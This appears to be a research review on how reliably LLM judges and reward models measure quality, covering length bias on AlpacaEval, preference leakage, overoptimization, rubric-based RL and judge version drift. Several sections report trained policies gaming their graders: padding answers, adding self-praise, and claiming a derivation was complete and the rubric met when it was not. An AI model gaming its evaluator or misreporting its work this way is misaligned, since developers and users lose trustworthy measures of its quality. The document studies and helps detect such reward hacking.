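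The developer therefore learns very little about the individual holdout prompts and can't easily tune a system to them. The number of questions the program can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set. However, the guarantee no longer holds if the developer overfits too often. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of overfitted ideas the method can handle grows only with the square of the set's size.

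The reusable holdout protects against luck but not against grader bias. It guarantees an accurate estimate of the average of whatever function the developer supplies. If that function is an LLM judge's score, the estimate is of the average score the judge would give over all such prompts. A judge that overrates long answers would overrate them on the holdout set too.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a different way to deal with luck after a prompt search. The researchers freeze a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly split a separate pool of questions in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In their experiments, this sometimes changed whether the tuned system appeared better than the default one. This approach has the same limitation, because both parts of the pool use the same scoring method.

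### Merging with a judge's score as fitness

Feng and colleagues also ran searches guided by reward models instead of correct answers. They trained one reward model to prefer long, comprehensive answers and another to prefer short, direct ones. Each search used 200 prompts, with 550 others for testing. Under the first reward model, the best original model scored 0.642 on the test prompts, and the search raised this to 0.770. Under the second, the search raised the best original score from 0.490 to 0.639.

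Both gains held up almost fully on new prompts, even though the two reward models rewarded opposite things. A gain that holds up on new prompts therefore shows that the search found what the grader rewards, but not that people would like the result.

In another experiment, thirteen annotators suggested 16 topics, such as electric vehicles and PhD applications. For each topic, an LLM judge, Google's Gemini, scored answers to 25 prompts from 1 to 10, and the search maximized the average score. Gemini's scores rose by 17.6 percent on average. People preferred the new model's answers 70.8 percent of the time, and scores on an automatic check of factual accuracy rose by 17.0 percent. This is good evidence that merging with an LLM judge can produce real gains.

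It is weaker evidence that the size of a judge's gain predicts how often people will prefer the new answers. Across the 16 topics, the increase in Gemini's score was almost uncorrelated with human preference. Gemini's score rose the most on PhD applications, by 1.36 points, and people preferred the new answers 64 percent of the time. It rose the least on Asian food, by 0.92 points, and people preferred the new answers 88 percent of the time. However, the increases were all fairly similar and each topic had few prompts, so noise may have hidden a modest relationship.

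Some newer work gives the judge a smaller role. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus et al., 2026) used a judge only to discard merges that wrote gibberish and to reject new tasks that were too similar to old ones. Scripts scored the merges on the tasks, and the researchers tested the survivors on standard benchmarks not used in the search. Groups of three merged models scored 4 points higher on average than three hand-picked models, counting a question as solved if any of the three got it right. By contrast, *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) relies on an LLM judge for the entire fitness score, but it evolves documents and other solutions rather than merged models.

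No study appears to have measured how well a grader agrees with people both before merging and on the merged models it helped choose. The known effects of luck apply directly to merging, because they arise from picking the highest of many noisy averages. The claim that merging exploits a grader's biases is inferred from other kinds of selection.

The closest measurement comes from search engines. Dietz and colleagues tested Umbrela, an LLM grader whose ranking of 60 search systems had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking by human assessors. They then had Umbrela reorder each system's results and compared the rankings again. The correlation fell to 0.63, and to 0.44 among the top 20 systems. Umbrela gave twelve of the reordered systems scores above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, while human assessors gave them 0.68 to 0.72.

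Human assessors still found that the reordering improved the search results. Umbrela was therefore useful within a search system, but its labels could no longer identify the best of the improved systems. This case is extreme because the systems used the grader's own labels directly. A search for the best way to merge systems adjusts only a few settings, so it would probably exploit a grader less.

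### AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, a popular chatbot leaderboard, shows what can happen when a whole field can see a grader's scores. For each of 805 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is the percentage of comparisons it is expected to win.

The usual evidence for AlpacaEval is its agreement with the public's votes on Chatbot Arena. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.94 across 38 models. This system-level correlation compares average scores for whole models, so it can be high even if the grader often disagrees with people about single answers. Dietz and colleagues cite research on conversational systems in which system-level correlation was perfect but agreement on individual labels was as low as 0.12.

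Despite this high correlation, the scores were easy to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50.0 to 64.3 percent. Asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9 percent. The request for detail raised Claude 2.1's rate from 15.7 to 24.4 percent, above an older GPT-4's 23.6 percent.

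AlpacaEval's creators knew that the judge liked long answers. They left the bias in because people showed a similar preference in the data they analysed. An agreement study counts a bias that people share as agreement. Once AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, models could raise their scores by writing longer answers in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

Dubois and colleagues corrected for length with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

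log-odds of winning = model + length difference + prompt difficulty

They fitted this to the existing comparisons and set the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate then varied only from 41.9 percent when it was asked for concise answers to 51.6 percent when it was asked for detailed ones. A measure of how much win rates depended on such requests fell from 25 to 10 percent. The correlation with Chatbot Arena rose to 0.98, although with 38 models this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

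The correction changed the leaderboard most for models with unusually long or short answers. Before the correction, Snorkel's tuned version of Mistral, an open model, had a win rate of 34.9 percent, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0, with answers almost twice as long. Afterward, it had 30.0 percent and Claude had 40.4. The models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with such models having exploited the length bias, but they had no record of what the developers had optimized for. Training on other graders that score long answers higher could have had the same effect.

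Human votes and deliberate changes in length revealed this problem. New prompts would not have, since GPT-4 Turbo would have preferred long answers to those as well. The correction covers only one bias and can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only some of the best ones whole. The resulting set had a win rate of 3.7 percent under the original scoring and 12.2 percent after the correction. Usami and colleagues note that other researchers have since obtained high win rates from LLM judges with outputs that had no useful content.

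### When the grader and the system share ancestry

A judge can also favour a system because the system was trained on the judge's own answers. Many developers train models on answers from a stronger model, and often use that same model as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether this inflates scores. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the small models, their "students", by comparing them two at a time.

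The researchers measured how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the win rates that both teachers gave that student, as a percentage of that average. If a judge gives its student 60 percent and the other teacher gives it 40 percent, the average is 50 percent and the excess is 10 points, or 20 percent of the average. Both judges grade the same answers, so a real difference in quality between the students would not by itself produce an excess.

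With GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess averaged 23.6 percent for students based on Mistral 7B and 27.9 percent for students based on Qwen 2.5 14B. But it was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so shared ancestry doesn't always cause a bias. In further tests with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

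| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Average excess |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked. But a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82 percent of the time, so the students had evidently picked up distinctive habits. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the excess for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.

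The effect on real leaderboards is less clear. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, which they class as students of GPT-4, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than in human votes. Three models are too few to show much. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked five models in the same order, even though the five included all three judges.

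Preference leakage could affect merging in particular, because a merged model inherits tendencies from all its source models. If one of them had been trained on the judge's answers, a search could raise the score the judge gives by weighting that model more heavily, even if the answers did not improve. This is also an inference, since Li and colleagues did not test merged models. A developer could check for it by having people, or a judge from an unrelated family, compare the winning merge with one that gives that source model less weight.

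## Training a system against the grader

The merging search that Akiba and colleagues ran adjusted six numbers. Training adjusts all of a model's weights, usually billions of them. Most of the experiments below used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs in a loop:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, often 8 or 16.
2. The grader scores every answer.
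3. The algorithm compares each score with the average for that prompt. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.
4. The adjusted policy answers the next batch of prompts.

As in best-of-n, only differences between answers to the same prompt matter. But in training, if the grader overrates some habit, the policy shows that habit more often in the next batch, which gives the algorithm more examples to reinforce.

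### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a system is optimized further against a grader. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a reference grader. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as imperfect graders. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and tracked the reference grader's score for the policy's answers.

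They measured how far the optimized system had moved from the original by its KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL = average of log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are an answer's probabilities under the optimized and original systems, and the average is over the optimized system's answers. The chi-squared divergence, which limits how much improvement a correlation can guarantee, uses the same ratio without the logarithm, so it grows much faster. For best-of-n, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

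Two formulas fitted the reference scores well. With d for the square root of KL, and the original policy's score set to zero:

best-of-n: reference score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: reference score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between reward models. Roughly, a reflects how much optimization helps at first, and b reflects how much the grader's errors reduce quality later. Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The small reward model's own score keeps rising past the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

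Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the original had the same effect on quality as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

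Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in quality, because with such errors quality would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers that differ from those the reward model was trained on. They also acknowledge that their curves leave out any difference between the reference grader and what people want.

The original curves didn't show clearly how much optimization a given amount of training data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule for this:

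achievable gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and KL)

Further optimization can still help until KL reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Beyond that, the comparisons can't support any more improvement, and the developer risks overoptimization. The KL that a developer allows should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. More data helps slowly, since going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M by only about 25 percent.

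Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a reference grader of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained about 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak quality. But a formula with plain log M did almost as well (99.0 against 99.2 percent for the smallest reward model without label noise), so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates training, but they didn't train a policy or ask human raters. The rule also gives no direct guidance for a prompted LLM judge, for which M has no obvious value.

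### Two graders with known agreement

Few training experiments include an agreement study on the policy's own answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) includes one, done before training, so its results show fairly directly what agreement predicts.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and an answer's score was the total weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The reference grader was a panel of three strong models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the researchers compared several possible graders' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. They chose a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

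| Grader | Subject | Agreement with panel | Criteria wrongly passed | Criteria wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Strong | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The last two columns are percentages of all criteria. The panel's scores suggest that the untrained model passed about 30 percent of them. On that assumption, the weak grader's kappa was about 0.6 for medicine and 0.5 for science, and the strong grader's was about 0.8 for both. The panel would have rejected 31 percent of the weak grader's passes in medicine and 44 percent in science, compared with 15 to 17 percent of the strong grader's.

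Mahmoud and colleagues then trained the policy four times, once for each combination of grader and subject, with otherwise identical settings. Every 25 steps, they checked its answers to 300 test questions and picked out the criteria that the training grader now passed but had failed at the previous check:

exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly passed criteria

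Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. The rate also rose by about 25 percentage points when the researchers repeated the medical run under the weak grader with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

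The rate would be above zero even if the policy learned nothing, because an answer that changes slightly between checks can get a wrong pass it didn't get before and count as newly passed. The strong grader's rates are not far above the share of its passes that the panel would have rejected before training. The rate can also rise just because the policy has stopped improving, since wrong passes then make up more of the new ones. But the weak grader's average score kept rising after the panel's levelled off, so the policy was raising its score without improving its answers.

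An outside test gave similar results. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 applied the rubrics.

| Training step | Trained with weak grader | Trained with strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

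The policy trained with the weak grader had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. It was still clearly better than the untrained model, and the panel's scores also remained well above where they started. The weak grader was therefore useful for about the first 200 steps, but its scores did not show when to stop training. The researchers trained only once in each setting, so the reversal might be larger or smaller in another run.

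### Which errors grew

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the grader had made:

- In 36 percent, the criterion had several parts and the grader passed an answer that met only some of them.
- In 35 percent, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- In 29 percent, the grader accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim.

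The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both graders and changed little during training. The policy got more credit through ordinary errors, not an exotic flaw, and a researcher could probably have found those errors by reading the disagreements in an agreement study.

A study with human raters would have made the weak grader look less risky. The researchers compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over passes and fails. The weak grader scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the strong one scored 80.2 and 80.1. A developer could easily have decided that four to six points weren't worth the extra cost of the strong grader.

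Those answers came from older GPT-4 models and different questions, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the graders' accuracy in training. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, agreeing with experts no better than the strong grader did, so some of the strong grader's apparent errors may really be the panel's.

### A warning sign that needs no second grader

Running three strong models at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each question. They then calculated how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

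gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would if given the rubric.

In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 during training, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training grader's score always peaked at or near the end. In the medical runs with the weak grader, stopping when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score for all three policy sizes. Choosing the version that the training grader scored highest would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

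The gap only measures whether the policy is getting closer to the answers it writes when it sees the rubric. If the rubric rewards the wrong things, the gap will indicate improvement while the answers get worse.

### When the rubric is the problem

The policy trained on medical questions with the strong grader seemed successful only when panel members used the rubric to judge it. With the rubric, they preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8 percent of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

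| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics rewarded adding material much more than avoiding mistakes. About 90 percent of the weight was on criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9 percent was on criteria about being correct or leaving something out. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims also rose. This fits their explanation, but they didn't test it by training on a more balanced rubric.

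The size of the decline depends partly on how the researchers instructed the judges. In the prompt without the rubric, they told the judges to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. No doctors compared the two models' answers, and some patients may prefer a complete answer to a concise one. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. But factual correctness fell on both sets of questions, which is hard to defend in medical advice.

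The HealthBench result also weakens the case for using a rubric score as the outside check. The same training raised the policy's HealthBench score by almost half, even though judges without the rubric rated its answers to HealthBench questions slightly worse overall. About 76 percent of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards answers for including things.

An agreement study like the one run before training can't detect this problem, because the grader and the panel use the same rubric. The strong grader's 92 percent agreement was evidence that it applied the rubric correctly, but not that the rubric described a good answer.

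### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, researchers can't easily tell which of a judge's biases a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias to the reward. Their system, CHERRL, uses two judges:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if a second judge finds the planted feature

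The planted feature was a set of particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed three-part format. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bias on two tasks, HealthBench and following precise instructions. They considered exploitation to have started at the step when the reward had clearly diverged from the ordinary judge's score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

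| Task | Planted bias | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Warm closing | None observed | – |
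| HealthBench | Format | None observed | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both, and a lower value means it was more common in unsuccessful answers. When the feature usually accompanied failure, exploitation began late, probably because learning to do the task well also discouraged the feature. This pattern is tentative because there were only six cases, but it held with smaller and larger bonuses.

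Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two settings with no exploitation, the policy rarely produced the feature, so the algorithm had little to reinforce. A training run can therefore finish without visible harm from a biased grader. A policy that trained for longer or tended to produce different outputs might still exploit the same bias.

The damage also varied widely between biases. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. Training with the bias for particular words raised it only to 44.4, and training with the bias for warm closings only to 43.2. Training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. These runs show how much harm one bias can do in a small model, but the ordinary judge is also a language model with its own biases, so even the training without a planted bias was not free of bias.

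A general benchmark missed some of the damage. Among the models trained to follow instructions, the self-praising model scored 23.7 on a strict test of that skill, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers in pairs, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may also favor the habits the model had learned.

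Training records can help identify when a policy began exploiting the grader. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that examines a policy's answers and rewards at different training steps, without seeing the ordinary judge's separate score. The best version dated the start of exploitation to within 16 steps in five of the six runs and was off by 82 steps in the other. Two simpler monitors raised no alarm in three of the runs. All six runs involved exploitation, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

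### The same judge with different instructions

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy had learned to claim success instead of answering the question. They trained it on science questions in two stages. It first imitated answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the score, then trained by reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

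After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy's answers averaged 0.830 out of 1, but a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2 percent of them for claiming to be correct or to meet the rubric. On a physics question that called for a derivation, the judge gave full marks to an answer that contained no derivation but claimed that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric.

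The researchers then told the same judge to regrade the flagged answers without crediting such claims and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average fell to 0.422, then to 0.404 after they removed credit for quotations that were missing or had no real content. In another run, in which the larger model had not been told to maximize the score, the policy learned to write outlines containing instructions such as "provide a quantitative example". Regrading lowered its average from 0.677 to 0.362.

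Qwen3-32B could evidently classify many of these answers as empty, but its original instructions didn't include checking for them. A sample of ordinary answers would probably have contained few cases where this omission mattered.

The same judge worked much better with a different first stage, in which the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that the larger model, which could see the rubric, gave to each next word. After reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7 percent of the policy's answers, and regrading them lowered the policy's average score from 0.894 to 0.889. Regrading only the flagged answers could hardly have lowered the average by much, and it would have missed any subtler exploitation. However, a different judge with similarly strict instructions graded every answer on separate test questions and also gave this method the highest scores.

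A grader's validity in training depends on the policy's starting habits as well as on the grader. The first policy may have learned from the larger model's answers to claim success, and the judge then rewarded that habit. An agreement study for one training method may therefore not apply to another, even with the same judge, rubric and questions.

### Whether accuracy predicts success in training

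Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, which is how often it scores the better answer highest. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built such a benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, from 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones. They found that accuracy strongly predicted how well a reward model worked in best-of-n. It predicted training results less reliably, and picking the top-scoring reward model was not enough, because results could be much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different families of models.

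Other comparisons give less reason to think that benchmark scores predict results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlate negatively with those results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37 for three benchmarks. But these three correlations seem to come from rankings of only six reward models, which is too few to show that accuracy is useless or that one benchmark predicts better than another.

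Accuracy can also be a poor guide for a theoretical reason. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on how far apart they are. For example, if four typical answers have true qualities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a reward model that scores them 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 is perfectly accurate, but the differences are too small to change the policy much. A reward model that scores them 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 puts one pair in the wrong order but pushes the policy much more strongly towards the best answer.

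Razin and colleagues prove that training must be slow if the scores of the policy's likely answers have low variance. The minimum training time grows as the variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve true quality arbitrarily more slowly than training with a very inaccurate one. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't solve this, because developers usually put rewards on a common scale. The variance depends on which answers a policy tends to give, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

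In the regrading experiment, the judge gave full marks to all eight of the policy's answers on 41.2 percent of the questions. The rubric score had no variance on those questions, so the algorithm could not use it to favor one answer over another.

Accuracy still matters under this theory. A reward model that makes training slow wastes computing time, while an inaccurate one can push the policy in the wrong direction, and Razin and colleagues note that lower accuracy makes exploitation more likely. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the grader with higher agreement also produced better results in both subjects. That study measured agreement on answers from the policy about to be trained, which is probably more informative than accuracy on a public benchmark of other models' answers.

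### How far a better grader helps

The results for larger reward models, the strong rubric grader and the reworded Qwen3-32B prompt all support the view that developers should simply use better graders.

However, the researchers wrote that prompt after they had seen how the policy was fooling the judge. The new instructions target claims of success and missing content, but a policy trained against the reworded judge might learn another way to fool it. The researchers didn't report training such a policy.

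The strong graders in these experiments were also much larger than the policies. GPT-OSS-120B has about 120 billion parameters in total, while the policy it graded had 7 billion. A company training its most capable model may have no stronger model to use as a grader. Larger policies didn't exploit a fixed grader noticeably more in either Gao and colleagues' or Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. This is mildly reassuring, but the largest policy had only 32 billion parameters.

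A better grader helps least when the rubric leaves out something important. Overall quality, judged without the rubric, fell 2.26 points in medicine when the model was trained against the weak grader and 0.95 points with the strong one. In science, it fell 1.65 and 0.31 points. Even in science, the judges preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 37.6 percent of the time.

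## Changes in the grader and in the human standard

An agreement study can go out of date even when nobody optimizes against the grader. It compares one version of the grader with one group of raters on one set of outputs, and any of the three can change later.

| Change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grader drift | The grader scores the same output differently | A provider updates the model behind an LLM judge |
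| Output shift | The same grader receives different outputs | A chatbot gains users in another country |
| Changed human standard | People rate the same output differently | Raters add a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake |

Papers use "judge drift" for both grader drift and output shift. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses it to mean a change in how the judge scores. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean a loss of agreement with people, which can happen even if the judge stays the same. The distinction matters because going back to an older version of the judge can undo grader drift but not output shift.

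### New versions of a grader

MagicSchool's pass rate fell overnight from 97 to 11 percent because of grader drift. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how common such changes are. Twelve LLM judges, including five pairs of an older and a newer model from the same company, scored 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. In all five pairs, the average score shifted by more than chance would explain, by as much as 133 points. A school that switched judges between two year groups could therefore see scores fall steeply even if both groups wrote equally well. Rescaling the scores with a set of human-rated essays cut this false decline from 133 points to 0.1.

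Agreement with people changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that the newer judges would become stricter or more lenient while agreement stayed the same. Repeating the agreement study would therefore usually have revealed a change. Correlation would have been a poor choice of coefficient, because all 12 judges had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, even though the strictest and the most lenient were 219 points apart on average.

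A developer can't always go back to the grader version used in the original study. One of Sunkavalli's judges, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable between the Portuguese and English parts of the experiment. Dietz and colleagues point out that providers may also update a model without notice, which can make an earlier validation impossible to reproduce.

A change in the average score is the easiest kind of drift to repair. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three effects of a new version:

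- A change of origin moves all the scores up or down but keeps their order. The developer can correct it by rescaling.
- A change of order makes some outputs swap places. No rescaling can undo this, so the developer has to score the old outputs again with the new judge.
- A loss of resolution gives nearly every output the same score. The developer should not use the new judge for that task.

They tested three version changes on proposals for machine learning research. The table shows what would happen if a developer kept the highest-scoring 30 percent of proposals.

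| Version change | Shift in average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (possibly zero) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, so its top 30 percent depended mostly on how ties were broken. Choosing at random would have changed 70 percent of the set. Some of the turnover with Qwen and Gemma is probably noise, because the judges' scores varied a little from run to run.

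The Mistral judge could still tell flawed proposals from clean ones when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects, finding more in the flawed ones. Rewording the scoring prompt also restored some of the spread in its scores. The same version worked normally on code reviews, so a developer who had checked it only on those would have had no warning of the problem with proposals.

Drift doesn't always make a grader worse. The new Qwen judge separated clean proposals from flawed ones by 3.17 standard deviations, up from 1.88 for its predecessor, and the new Gemma judge separated them by 3.92, up from 1.00. The old agreement study was out of date for these judges too, but a new one might well have found higher agreement.

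A grader can drift even when the underlying model stays the same. *QuantiBias* (2026) describes a Gemini judge that labeled some of the same 150 answers differently a day later. The likely cause was the program the researchers used to send requests to the judge, which had updated itself overnight and begun adding about 520 tokens of its own text before their prompt. The researchers switched off automatic updates and rescored the affected comparisons in a single day.

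### Telling a changed grader from a worse system

Companies that run chatbots often have an LLM judge score a stream of conversations, and investigate when the average falls. A fall can mean that the chatbot got worse or that the judge got stricter. Li's method separates the two with an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs with frozen human ratings:

1. Before monitoring starts, people rate the anchor outputs. Nobody changes these ratings afterwards.
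2. The judge scores the whole anchor set, which establishes the normal gap between its scores and the human ones.
3. During monitoring, the judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor for every five new outputs from the system.
4. One running test checks whether the gap on the anchors has moved away from normal.
5. Another running test checks whether the scores of the system's new outputs have fallen.

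The test on the anchors works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each anchor score:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × (normal gap − current gap))

This version bets that the judge has become stricter, and a second version bets that it has become more lenient. The program sets the size of each bet before it reads the score. If the judge hasn't changed, the current gap equals the normal gap on average, so the bets are fair and the wealth has no tendency to grow. Someone who makes fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 percent chance of ever multiplying their money by 100. Li's main experiment ran ten tests, one in each direction for each of five qualities. Raising an alarm only when a test's wealth reaches 100 times its starting amount therefore keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 10 percent, no matter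 how long the monitoring lasts or how often someone checks the results.

Li's rule then attributes the change to the judge if the anchors trigger an alarm before the system's scores do, or within a set number of outputs after they do. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the system. The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the system's scores, which may trigger their alarm first.

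Li tried the method on streams of 1,200 chatbot answers from HelpSteer2, a public collection with human ratings, and introduced a change after the first 300. Li repeated the experiment with human-rated summaries. The tests used 200 anchors and 60 runs for each condition.

| Result | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the method detected a new judge version | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
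| Runs in which it blamed the judge after a change of prompt | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, Li's test | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, usual rolling test | 75% | 67% |

For the new version, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1. The method typically needed about 500 outputs, and so about 100 anchor scores, to detect this change. Two of the 60 detections on chatbot answers seem to have been false alarms raised before the change, because a separate comparison in the paper reports a detection rate of 97 percent.

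The new version was more lenient, so it could hardly have made the system look worse. Changing the prompt was a harder test of attribution. Li told the same model to mark more strictly, which lowered most scores and set off alarms about the system. The rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 300 outputs, but in only 91 with a waiting period of 50.

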